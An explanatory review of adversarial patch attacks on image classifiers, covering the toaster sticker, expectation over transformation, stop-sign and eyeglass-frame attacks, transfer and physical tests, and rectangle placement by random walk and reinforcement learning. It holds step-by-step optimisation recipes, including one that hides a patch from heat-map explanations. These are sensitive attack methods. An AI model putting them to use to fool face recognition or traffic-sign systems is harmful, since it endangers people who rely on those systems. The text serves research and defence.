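# Adversarial patch attacks on image classifiers: optimised textures, reinforcement learning and natural-image patches

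## What an adversarial patch is and how the attack began

An adversarial patch is a small, visible region placed in an image to make a classifier give the wrong label. A classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "cat" or "photocopier". The patch replaces the pixels under it and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. It can be a block of coloured noise, a sticker on a road sign or a piece of another photograph. Computer-vision researchers have worked on these attacks since about 2016, both because an attacker can print a patch and carry it into a real scene and because a classifier's failures give clues about which parts of an image it relies on.

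### Class scores and gradients

Many of the experiments in this field attack neural networks that learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Such a network takes in an image as a long list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. From these it computes one raw score per class. A last step, called softmax, turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

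$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of class $i$, and $p_i$ is what people loosely call the network's confidence in that class. The class with the largest $p_i$ becomes the label.

Suppose a network had only three classes and gave a picture raw scores of 5 for photocopier, 3 for cat and 1 for toaster. Softmax would turn these into probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the cat score rose to 6 and the others stayed the same, the probability of cat would rise to 0.73 and that of photocopier would fall to 0.27, although the evidence for a photocopier would be as strong as before. An attacker can therefore change the classification by adding enough evidence for another class, without hiding the original object.

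The attacker uses the gradient to decide how to change the image. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which a chosen score would rise or fall if that value changed slightly. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate the gradient with little computation using backpropagation, which is also used to train networks. The attacker moves each value a little in the direction that shifts the score as intended, recomputes the gradient for the new image, and repeats.

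A white-box attack uses the target model's gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. The attacker can search for a patch by submitting many images to the model, each of which is called a query, or design the patch on a surrogate model, which stands in for the target and is open to inspection. In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, which covers 69 papers, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) rate white-box attacks as the most efficient kind.

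Attacks can also be targeted, aiming for one chosen wrong label, or untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 labels. A patch can be image-specific (fitted to one picture), universal (meant to work on any picture) or class-universal (meant to work on any picture of one class). A universal patch has to rely on its own pattern because it can't exploit the incidental features of a particular image, as an image-specific patch can.

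### Replacing pixels and nudging them

The patch operation fits in one line:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = (1 - M)\cdot x + M\cdot p$$

The original image is $x$ and the patch is $p$. The mask $M$ is a grid the size of the image, with ones where the patch goes and zeros elsewhere, and the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. If a pixel is 0.3 in the photograph and 0.9 in the patch, it becomes 0 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 where the mask is 1 and stays at 0.3 where the mask is 0. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, use this formula to build a benchmark of ten ready-made patches, each 50 × 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, or about 5 per cent of the area. They point out that the operation is differentiable, so gradient descent can design $p$ directly.

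The older kind of attack, the small-norm perturbation, adds a faint pattern $\delta$ to the whole picture, $x_{\text{adv}} = x + \delta$. The size of the pattern is usually measured by one of three norms: $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel value, $L_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, and $L_0$ is the number of pixels changed. A typical small-norm attack changes every pixel but keeps $L_\infty$ so small that a person sees no difference. A patch instead changes few pixels, but changes them as much as the range of colours permits.

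An intermediate method, used in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025), adds noise only inside a mask, giving $x + M\cdot\delta$. On a single image, if the noise has no size limit, this is equivalent to replacing the masked pixels with a patch $p$, because the attacker can choose $\delta = p - x$ under the mask. Across several images the two methods differ, because the same $p$ puts identical pixels into every image, while the same $\delta$ lets each original image show through. An opaque sticker on a real object replaces what it covers, whichever formula its designer used.

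### From invisible noise to visible patches, 2013 to 2018

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images deliberately altered, almost invisibly, to make a network err. They looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$, measured by its $L_2$ norm, that would make the classifier give $x + r$ a chosen label while every pixel stayed in its legal range. With AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, they got randomly chosen photographs classified as "ostrich" at an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the figures hardly readable but left 51 per cent of them correctly labelled, whereas designed changes of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. Between 2 and 87 per cent of the designed examples, depending on the pair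 of networks, also worked on a network they were not made for, which is why a surrogate model is useful to an attacker.

Why should such faint changes matter? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause is simple addition. A unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker shifts each of $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$, always in the direction of that input's weight, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The limit $\epsilon$ can be tiny because $n$ is huge. A 224 × 224 colour image holds 150,528 numbers, so a shift of one grey level in 255 everywhere moves the sum by about 590 average weights. From this they derived a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

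$$\eta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $J$ is the loss that training tries to reduce, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label. On the digits, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, it gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9 per cent. Small-norm examples remain a live research subject, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) attests.

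The same calculation makes the success of patches less surprising. A patch covering 2 per cent of that image controls about 3,000 numbers. If it can change each by half the range on average, the weighted sum shifts by about 1,500 times the average weight, more than twice the shift from the whole-image nudge. This is only a rough estimate, because real networks are not linear over steps that large, but it suggests that a patch's small size does not in itself protect the classifier.

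Attackers initially turned to visible regions because printing errors overwhelmed subtle changes to an image. In 2016 Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, set out to fool face-recognition networks. When they could alter every pixel of a face in a digital file, they succeeded every time, with a mean change of 1.7 per pixel. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, about thirteen times as large. So they confined the attack to the frames of a pair of glasses, about 6.5 per cent of the image, and let the colours there change freely. They optimised the colours over several photographs of the wearer, with small random shifts and rotations of the frames, and added penalties to the objective for abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels and for colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

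Three of the authors wore the printed frames, which cost about 22 cents a pair. Their untargeted attacks ("dodging") worked in at least 80 per cent of images. Success in the targeted attacks ("impersonation") varied widely: one author passed as Milla Jovovich in 87.87 per cent of his images, another as Clive Owen in only 16.13 per cent. The author who dodged recognition in 80 per cent of images needed larger frames, covering over 10 per cent of the image. The authors suspect that the network associated glasses with him because he was the only one of its training subjects who wore them. The test involved only three people, in fairly steady poses and a room without outside windows, so it shows that the attack can work, but the exact rates deserve little weight. It did establish that an attack could be printed and confined to one region of the image, though each pair of frames suited only its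 wearer.

Fawzi and Frossard, in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, had shown a month earlier that the region need not carry any designed pattern. They covered parts of face photographs with three rectangles, setting every covered pixel to zero, and used a random-walk search to find positions and sizes that changed the label while covering little of the picture. The classifier then labelled Aamir Khan as Craig Robinson and Daniel Craig as Anna Gunn. A fairly small box over the nose was often enough. They mainly wanted to measure robustness to everyday disturbances such as occlusion, and fraud was a secondary concern. They give no success rate for the rectangles, only examples that worked. Placement alone caused these errors, which matters for the later history, but the failure is a weaker one because a box over the nose removes evidence that a person would use too.

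Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) took the attack outdoors in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign so that a white-box sign classifier would output "Speed Limit 45". To find where the classifier was weakest, they first optimised a perturbation over the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured few changed pixels. They then placed a mask over those spots, shaped to look like graffiti or street art, and optimised again over photographs taken at many distances and angles. The art-like stickers produced the target label in all 15 combinations of distance and angle in the stationary test, and in 84.8 per cent of sampled video frames from a car driving up to the sign. The classifier labelled the clean sign correctly throughout.

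Those rates came from a network that distinguished 17 kinds of sign, tested on images the experimenters had cropped by hand. With a looser, pseudo-random crop, the targeted rate fell to 70 per cent. Some of the stationary successes were narrow. At five feet and 45 degrees, the network scored "Speed Limit 45" at 0.37 and "Stop" at 0.31. Fooling a classifier also did not guarantee fooling a detector, which must first find the sign in a wider scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts a test in which the stickers did not fool leading detectors of the time, but Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of their method did fool one. Each sticker pattern also had to be computed for a particular sign, a requirement that *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) later removed.

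Late in 2017, *Adversarial Patch*, by Brown, Mané and colleagues, introduced a single printed sticker meant to fool classifiers in any scene. A few weeks later, *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) gave a clear digital example of a patch that works without covering anything important. It placed a 42 × 42 square in 299 × 299 ImageNet pictures, covering just under 2 per cent of the pixels, near a corner where it would usually miss the main object. The optimisation raises the target class's raw score and lowers that of whichever class currently leads. It converged faster using these raw scores, before softmax makes them depend on one another.

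The success rate in their first experiment depended on how success was defined. With a patch fitted to one picture and one position, 79 per cent of attempts reached the target class with at least 90 per cent confidence, 91 per cent made it the top class, and 98 per cent produced some wrong label. (The paper is inconsistent, giving the number of attempts as both 100 and 110, and the first success rate later as 75 out of 100.) These patches were also allowed pixel values outside the legal range, which no screen could display. Shifting a patch by a single pixel restored the original label.

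To make a universal version, Karmon and colleagues trained the patch on 100 pictures, choosing a picture and a position at random at each step and keeping pixel values within the legal range. They then tested it in the bottom right corner of 100 new pictures. The patch changed the top class in 78.9 per cent of attempts, nearly always to the target class, which came top in 74.1 per cent. "Baseball" worked as a target on almost every picture, but "volcano" worked on very few, which the researchers tentatively suggested was because a volcano needs a large overall shape.

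Karmon and colleagues also tested Brown and colleagues' suggestion that a patch works by being far more salient to the network than real objects. They took patched images, followed the gradient over the whole picture until the label changed back, and looked for the 42 × 42 square that had changed most. For the legal-range patches, this square overlapped the patch in under 1 per cent of cases when they ranked squares by their largest single change, and in just over 5 per cent when they ranked them by total change. They concluded that the network does not identify the patch as the source of its error. However, a square chosen at random would overlap the patch 2 or 3 per cent of the time, so the first result is below chance and the second is about double it. The gradient also shows only where changes would now most easily alter the score, not what caused the original error. The patch was the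 only thing that had changed in the images, so it caused the error even if the gradient points elsewhere.

### A cat on a photocopier

Karmon and colleagues noticed that many of their patches had fur, eyes or beaks, like a miniature of the target class. Whether such patches are natural depends on what "natural" means. It could mean that the patch's pixels came from a photograph, that the patch looks like a photograph, or that the whole edited image could have been a photograph. In the case of a cat photograph pasted over a photograph of a photocopier, small changes to the example change which of these are true.

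| Version of the example | Patch pixels from a photograph? | Patch looks like one? | Whole image could be one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph pasted in unchanged | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Same cat, pixels invisibly adjusted towards "toaster" | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Noise-like texture optimised for "toaster", pasted in | No | No | Hardly |
| That texture printed, taped to the machine and photographed | No | No | Yes |

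The last column is awkward because the answer depends on how strictly we define the natural-image domain, the range of images that cameras produce from real scenes. A cat could sit on a photocopier, but a pasted rectangle showing a cat has its own background, lighting and four straight edges, so the result doesn't look like an ordinary scene. Yet somebody could tape a print of the cat to the machine and take nearly the same picture. Strictly, then, the domain covers anything a camera could record, which includes almost anything printable, such as the stickers on the stop sign. Most patched images fall outside it if we count only what cameras usually record.

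Researchers tend to mean the looser reading when they write of a "manifold" of natural images, a thin region of the space of all possible images where photographs lie. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) suggests that adversarial examples may work because they leave that region. Pintor and colleagues apply the idea to their patches, which they say are likely to push a picture off the manifold because they introduce a false association with the target label. This is plausible for an optimised texture, but it is harder to apply to the unchanged photograph of a cat, since that photograph and the one it is placed on both lie in the region and only their combination is odd.

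The origin of the pixels distinguishes the types of patch more clearly. To make an optimised patch, an attacker adjusts the pixels, or the input to the generator that produces them, to fool a model. A natural patch comes unchanged from a photograph. The attacker may still search thousands of photographs and positions for a combination that works, which fits the attack to the model without altering any pixels in the patch.

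## The 2017 toaster sticker, one optimised patch for every image

The best-known optimised patch is the sticker that Brown and colleagues designed to make classifiers output "toaster". They meant it to work in any scene, rather than for one wearer or one sign, so their design method had to allow for different backgrounds and for variation in the patch's position, apparent size and rotation.

### Averaging over scenes and positions

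The method, expectation over transformation, comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. A pattern computed for one exact image often stops working when the camera moves or the light changes. Athalye and colleagues therefore put those changes inside the optimisation. They chose a distribution $T$ of transformations, such as rotations, rescalings and changes of brightness, and looked for the altered image $x'$ that maximises

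$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}$ means an average over transformations $t$ drawn from $T$. The first term is the average log-probability of the target class $y_t$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises visible difference $d$ from the original image $x$. The full average can't be computed exactly, so the researchers estimated it from fresh transformations drawn at each gradient step.

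They tried this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random target classes, and the classifier gave the target label under 96.4 per cent of random transformations on average. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a texture optimised for "rifle" and a baseball with one optimised for "espresso", and photographed each 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of its photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59.

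Brown and colleagues changed the objective in two ways. They dropped the penalty on visible difference, because a patch may be conspicuous, and they averaged over photographs and locations as well as transformations:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\ t\sim T,\ l\sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y}\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here $p$ is the patch, $\hat{y}$ is the target class, $x$ is a photograph from the training set $X$, $l$ is a location and $t$ is a rotation and rescaling of the patch. The operator $A$ transforms the patch and pastes it into the photograph at that location. One training step goes like this:

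1. The attacker draws some photographs at random, and for each one a random location, rotation and size.
2. The attacker turns and resizes the current patch accordingly and writes it over the pixels of each photograph.
3. The classifier processes the patched photographs, and the attacker reads off the log-probability of "toaster" for each.
4. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the average log-probability back through the classifier, and then through the resizing and rotation, to the patch's own pixels.
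5. The attacker moves those pixels a little in the direction that raises the average, and starts again with new draws.

The photographs and the classifier's weights stay fixed throughout. Pintor and colleagues made each of their patches by running 5,000 passes over just 20 photographs. They copied their rotation range, 22.5 degrees either way, from Brown and colleagues.

The logarithm makes failures count for more than they would in a plain average. Suppose one patch gives "toaster" a probability of 0.5 in each of two scenes, and another gives it 0.98 in the first scene and 0.02 in the second. Both patches average 0.5, but their average log-probabilities are −0.69 and −1.97, so the first patch scores higher. The gradient also gives failures more weight. With softmax, the derivative of $\log p_{\hat{y}}$ with respect to the target's raw score is $1 - p_{\hat{y}}$, which is 0.98 in the scene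 where the second patch fails and 0.02 in the scene where it works. The scenes where the patch still fails therefore contribute most to each update.

Step 4 is possible because turning and resizing a patch only takes weighted sums of its pixels. If the patch shrinks to half its width, each pixel in the photograph becomes an average of four patch pixels, and backpropagation returns a quarter of the gradient to each of the four. Detail finer than that averages out, so a patch that has to work at many sizes can't depend on it. Athalye and colleagues noted that an attacker generally needs a larger change to withstand a wider range of transformations.

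### Five networks and a real toaster

Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet networks: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. In the ensemble condition, they trained one patch on all five and averaged its success across them. In the single-model condition, they trained and tested on one network. In the black-box condition, they trained on four networks and tested on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster. They tested each patch size on 400 randomly chosen images, placing the patch at a random location in each.

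The 2017 paper presents its results as curves. Karmon and colleagues put the white-box success rate at roughly 90 per cent once the patch covers about 10 per cent of the image. Disguising the patch as tie-dye raised the required area to about 35 per cent. In a 299 × 299 image, 10 per cent is a square about 95 pixels wide, five times the area of Karmon and colleagues' own patches.

With 400 images, chance could move a 90 per cent result by about three points either way, which is precise enough for comparing curves that lie far apart. The choice of networks is a bigger concern. VGG16 and VGG19 are two sizes of the same design, and Brown and colleagues don't state which network they held out in the black-box condition. If it was one of that pair, the attacker had trained the patch on a network very similar to the target.

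The toaster picture did much worse than the optimised patches. This control tests whether the attack works simply by adding a second object to the scene, since a photograph with a toaster pasted into it does contain a toaster, and a classifier that has to give one label might reasonably give that one. The patches did better, so the optimised pattern must supply something that this toaster picture lacked. Another toaster picture might have done better than this one, however, so the control doesn't show how well the best unaltered picture would work.

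For the physical demonstration, Brown and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. They then put the printed sticker on the table, leaving the banana in plain view, and VGG16 labelled the new photograph "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. However, VGG16 was one of the five networks on which they had trained the patch, and they don't report a success rate for the printed sticker across many scenes.

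They also tried the sticker on Demitasse, a phone application that recognises objects and whose network they had not used in training. The attack transferred only to some extent, and only when the patch filled a significant part of the picture. They suspected the printing because, unlike Sharif and colleagues, they had not restricted the patch to colours that a printer reproduces well. But the unknown network could also have weakened the attack. To separate the two effects, they would have had to feed the application digital images or test a held-out network on photographs of the same print.

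### The salience explanation

Brown and colleagues reason that because an ImageNet photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, a network has to learn which item is the most prominent, or "salient". They believe the patch determines the label because it is much more salient than any object in the real world. They therefore predicted that an object detector, which locates and labels each object in a picture separately, would label a toaster patch as a toaster and treat the rest of the picture as usual.

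Later patches against detectors show that a patch's influence can extend beyond its edge when a model doesn't have to choose a single label. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) presents a patch that makes YOLOv3, a widely used detector, miss almost every object in the picture, including those far from the patch. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), patches pasted digitally into aerial images produced many false detections and suppressed real ones outside the patch area. Researchers designed these patches to attack detectors, so the results don't show exactly what the toaster sticker would have done.

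*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) offers a more mechanical explanation, based on ResNet-50. This network reduces a picture to a coarse grid of local features before it computes the class scores. Applying the last layer to each grid position separately gives class scores for that position, and the network's overall raw scores are the averages of these local scores. A local feature can draw on a region of up to 483 × 483 pixels, larger than a standard 224 × 224 input, although the centre of the region counts for far more than the edges. A small patch can therefore affect many grid positions at once.

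Xiang and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet pictures with patches covering 3 per cent of the pixels, and ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.9 per cent of the patched pictures. The share of grid positions whose own top class was wrong rose from 59.9 to 84.4 per cent. ResNet-50 usually labels clean pictures correctly even though most of their positions are wrong, so the number of wrong positions can't be the whole explanation. The size of the scores also matters, because the patches produced extremely large local scores for the wrong class and a few huge values can dominate a plain average.

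For example, suppose that on a 7 × 7 grid, 44 positions each give "cat" a score of 10 and "toaster" 0, while five positions near the patch each give "toaster" 100 and "cat" 0. The averages are 9.0 for "cat" and 10.2 for "toaster", so "toaster" wins even though it has the higher score at only about a tenth of the positions.

If "salient" means that the patch supplies more evidence for its class than a real object would, both this experiment and the toaster control support the explanation. It is much less clear that the network singles out the patch as the most important region. Karmon and colleagues' gradient test left that open, and heat maps, which researchers use to display the regions behind a decision, can't settle the matter either. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) gives a method for training a universal patch $z$ on two goals together:

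$$\arg\min_{z}\ \sum_{n}\Big[\ell_{ce}(\tilde{x}_n;t)+\lambda\sum_{ij}\big(\hat{G}^t(\tilde{x}_n)\odot m\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, $\tilde{x}_n$ is a patched picture and $t$ is the target class. The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the target. The second adds up the heat map $\hat{G}^t$ inside the patch's mask $m$, so minimising it lowers the importance that the map assigns to the patch. An attacker who can lower both terms can cause an error and keep the heat map from revealing its source.

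### Transfer to other networks

Brown and colleagues' claim that a patch needs no knowledge of the target classifier depends on patches transferring from one network to another. Pintor and colleagues tested this more widely in 2022 with their ImageNet-Patch benchmark. They trained ten universal patches on AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet together, then pasted each one, with random shifts and rotations, into 5,000 test images. The percentages below are averages over those images for some of the networks.

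| Network | Used to train the patches? | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, patched | Target class first | Target class in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 58.0 | 9.4 | 61.0 | 92.6 |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 69.7 | 28.9 | 43.1 | 83.9 |
| AlexNet | Yes | 56.2 | 11.3 | 25.6 | 61.3 |
| Inception v3 | No | 69.6 | 41.2 | 10.6 | 42.6 |
| GoogLeNet | No | 69.7 | 46.9 | 9.0 | 48.2 |
| MobileNet | No | 73.7 | 54.1 | 1.7 | 14.1 |
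| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (Salman and colleagues) | No | 64.1 | 48.6 | 0.3 | 3.4 |

Targeted success was 26 to 61 per cent on the training networks and about 10 per cent or less on the others. The patches still had some of the intended effect there, lifting the target into GoogLeNet's top ten classes for nearly half of the pictures, compared with 1 per cent by chance. The network in the last row was hardened by training on small-norm adversarial examples. The patches almost never produced their target class on it, but its accuracy still dropped by 15 points. Some of that loss must come from the patch covering part of the object, since Pintor and colleagues found that random patches also lower accuracy.

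A determined attacker could probably do more than these numbers show, because the patches were small and trained on few photographs and only three networks, which were already old. The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest, because many current classifiers are vision transformers and none of the networks in the table are. A vision transformer cuts the picture into a grid of square tiles and, in every layer, updates each tile using information from all the others.

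Patch attacks can still succeed against the newer vision transformers. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) cites an earlier universal patch, G-Patch, that reached up to 97.1 per cent success on ViT-B/16, a standard model of this type. It also claims that its own patches have high targeted success rates on both convolutional networks and transformers, without using the victim model's gradients.

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned four pre-trained transformers to tell pictures of people from pictures without them, then measured how often a patch made each model miss a person. The rate was 99.97 per cent for DINO, 66.40 per cent for a Google model trained on the standard ImageNet dataset, 65.17 per cent for the newer DINOv3, and 40.04 per cent for a second Google model trained on the larger ImageNet-21k.

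These rates are hard to compare with the toaster results because the networks had only two classes to choose from and the patches covered 30 to 60 per cent of the picture at random positions, often hiding much of the person. A blank square of that size might also cause many misclassifications. Cools and colleagues present the outcome as transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but they list a separate number of training steps for each target model, which suggests that they optimised a patch for each one. If so, the method transferred, but the patches did not need to.

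They also suggest that larger pre-training sets make a network more resilient. The two Google models fit that idea, but DINOv3 learned from far more images than either and was about as vulnerable as the weaker of the two. Each model had only one patch, so the differences may reflect how well each optimisation went as much as the networks themselves.

### Printed patches at different distances and angles

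Brown and colleagues measured success rates by pasting a flat patch into a flat picture. They varied its location, size and rotation, but a real sticker is also foreshortened when photographed from the side. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured how this affects printed patches. They chose seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and an envelope, and designed a targeted patch for each from a single photograph, called the anchor view. They stuck the printed patch on the object and photographed it from many positions, taking about 305 images per object. They tested the patches on the same vision transformer they had used to design them.

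For comparison, they predicted each result with the usual shortcut, which warps the digital patch to match the viewpoint and pastes it into a clean rendering of the scene.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Success of printed patch (%) | Success predicted by pasting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57 | 50.02 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22 | 57.66 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19 | 59.85 |
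| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71 | 44.47 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96 | 47.19 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89 | 55.60 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70 | 13.89 |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24 | 8.33 |
| All | All | 45.26 | 51.72 |

The overall prediction looks fairly accurate only because its errors partly cancel. Pasting underestimated the patch's success rate when the camera faced it, but overestimated it at close range and a steep angle, predicting 60 per cent success where the printed patch almost never worked. Between one and three metres, however, the steepest views had the highest success rate of all, so success does not simply decline with angle. With only seven objects, a few easy ones could dominate such a group, so the individual rows are less reliable than the finding that viewpoint matters a great deal.

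In their main method, Yuan and Zhang build a three-dimensional model of the real scene from photographs instead of pasting in the patch. They attach the patch to the object's surface in the model and render the result from any viewpoint. This predicted an overall success rate of 45.96 per cent, very close to the real 45.26, but beyond three metres it too was far off, predicting 42 per cent for the frontal views when the real rate was 25.

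They then used such models of 59 other scenes to test which parts of the design method matter. Patches made without expectation over transformation worked almost only near the anchor view. Strong random transformations considerably widened the range of successful viewpoints, but even stronger ones brought no consistent further gain. Nearly all the benefit across viewing angles came from geometric transformations (rotation, scaling, shifting and perspective). Patches trained only against blur and noise, or only against the effects of a poor camera, had success rates close to zero from most viewpoints. These results are good evidence for expectation over transformation, the idea Brown and colleagues took from Athalye and colleagues.

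A penalty on unprintable colours made little difference in the same experiments. The scenes were rendered, so no printer altered the colours, and the experiments could not have detected any benefit from printable ones. The result therefore does not count against Brown and colleagues' guess about why their sticker did poorly on the phone. Yuan and Zhang also fitted each patch to one object and one view, while Brown and colleagues trained theirs on many backgrounds, so none of Yuan and Zhang's success rates apply directly to the toaster sticker.

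Results outside the laboratory are mixed. The overhead-detection researchers, whose patches had worked when pasted into aerial images, printed one at four feet square, fixed it to the roof of a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. They found no frame in which it worked as intended. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), however, claims that its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a car's commercial recognition system in real driving. Its method tailored each pattern to a type of sign, which is easier than making one sticker for every scene.

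Published attacks can reach 100 per cent success against particular functions of particular commercial traffic-sign systems, but their success across commercial systems as a whole is much lower than the academic results would suggest. One likely reason is a common design called spatial memorisation, in which the car keeps a sign in memory once it has recognised it. Fooling the classifier in a few frames then does little to hide a sign that the system has already read correctly in another.

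## Grey rectangles placed by reinforcement learning

*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 black-box attacks, calls an attack score-based if it needs the classifier's probabilities or raw scores, and decision-based if it needs only the final label. Placing plain rectangles is one of the simplest score-based attacks, because the attacker only has to search for positions and sizes, without designing a pattern.

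### Sampling a classifier's weak spots

Fawzi and Frossard described the three rectangles that they put over a face with twelve numbers, the coordinates of two opposite corners of each rectangle. Call these twelve numbers $s$. They looked for arrangements that make the following product large:

$$\big(1-p_y(s)\big)\; e^{-O(s)/\sigma^2}$$

Here $p_y(s)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label once the rectangles are in place, so the first factor is the probability of an error. The second factor shrinks as the number of covered pixels, $O(s)$, grows, and $\sigma$ controls how fast. Each arrangement requires one query.

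Drawing rectangles at random would waste most of the queries on an accurate classifier, because few small rectangles do any harm. Metropolis–Hastings sampling takes a random walk instead:

1. Start with three random rectangles and query the classifier.
2. Shift all twelve coordinates by small random amounts (Fawzi and Frossard used a standard deviation of 5) and query again.
3. Divide the new value of the product by the old one. If the ratio is at least 1, keep the new rectangles. Otherwise, keep them with a probability equal to the ratio.
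4. Repeat from step 2. Fawzi and Frossard did this 1,000 times.

Suppose the current rectangles give an error probability of 0.2, and a new arrangement of the same area gives 0.3. The ratio is 1.5, so the walk moves there. If the next candidate gives 0.15, the ratio is 0.5, and the walk moves back half of the time. These backward steps let it leave an arrangement that no small shift can improve. (With shifts that favour some directions over others, the ratio needs a correction, which is Hastings's addition to the original Metropolis method.)

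In the long run, how often the walk visits each arrangement is proportional to the product. That suited Fawzi and Frossard, who wanted a varied collection of weak spots to diagnose a classifier, but an attacker needs only one good arrangement.

They report $\sigma = 2000$, but with the formula as printed, that value would make the area penalty almost vanish, since covering an entire 224 × 224 picture would multiply the product by about 0.99. Either the formula or the value is probably wrong.

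### Twelve choices in a row

*PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) kept the three grey rectangles but replaced the random walk with reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent makes choices, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded choices become more likely. Here the environment is the picture together with the classifier, and each action sets one corner coordinate. Each rectangle needs four coordinates, so the agent takes twelve actions to place all three. If each coordinate can take 224 values, there are about $10^{28}$ possible sequences of actions.

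The agent's policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, is a small neural network made of an LSTM and a fully connected layer. An LSTM processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar design to search for lighting and camera settings that make a classifier fail on rendered 3D objects. There, the fully connected layer turns the LSTM's summary into one score per option, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The program draws one option at random according to these probabilities and feeds it back into the LSTM, whose updated summary determines the probabilities for the next choice.

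The probability of a complete arrangement $a$ is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

$$P(a)=\prod_{t=1}^{12}P(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

The conditioning matters because a coordinate is useful only in combination with the others. A right edge at column 120 makes a thin strip if the left edge is at column 115 and a wide block if it is at column 20.

### The reward and one update

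After the twelfth choice, the attacker places the rectangles, queries the classifier and computes the reward:

$$r=\begin{cases}\ln(1-y)-A(a)/\sigma^2 & \text{untargeted}\\[2pt] \ln y'-A(a)/\sigma^2 & \text{targeted}\end{cases}$$

Here $y$ is the probability of the true class, $y'$ that of the target class, and $A(a)$ the area the rectangles cover. The untargeted reward is the logarithm of Fawzi and Frossard's product, so with the same $\sigma$ the two methods would rank every arrangement identically and differ only in how they search for a good one.

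The logarithm makes the untargeted reward favour early progress. Lowering the true-class probability from 0.99 to 0.90 adds 2.30 to the reward, but lowering it from 0.20 to 0.10 adds only 0.12. By then the agent can gain more by shrinking the rectangles. The reward also requires the classifier's scores. If the classifier returned only labels, the attacker would have to treat $1-y$ as 0 until the first success, and the logarithm would be minus infinity for every failure. Mahmood and Rathbun nevertheless classify PatchAttack as a "non-traditional" attack rather than a score-based one, because it sets no limit on the norm of the change.

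Yang and colleagues train the policy on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-r\cdot\ln P$$

This is the policy-gradient method. Write $w$ for the policy's weights. The attacker wants to raise the expected reward, which is the sum of $P(a)\,r(a)$ over all arrangements. Only $P$ depends on $w$, and $\nabla_w P = P\,\nabla_w \ln P$, so

$$\nabla_w\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_w\ln P(a)\big]$$

The attacker can estimate the right-hand side by sampling some arrangements, multiplying each reward by the gradient of $\ln P$ and averaging. The attacker computes that gradient through their own policy network and needs only the reward $r$ from the classifier, so the method works on a black box.

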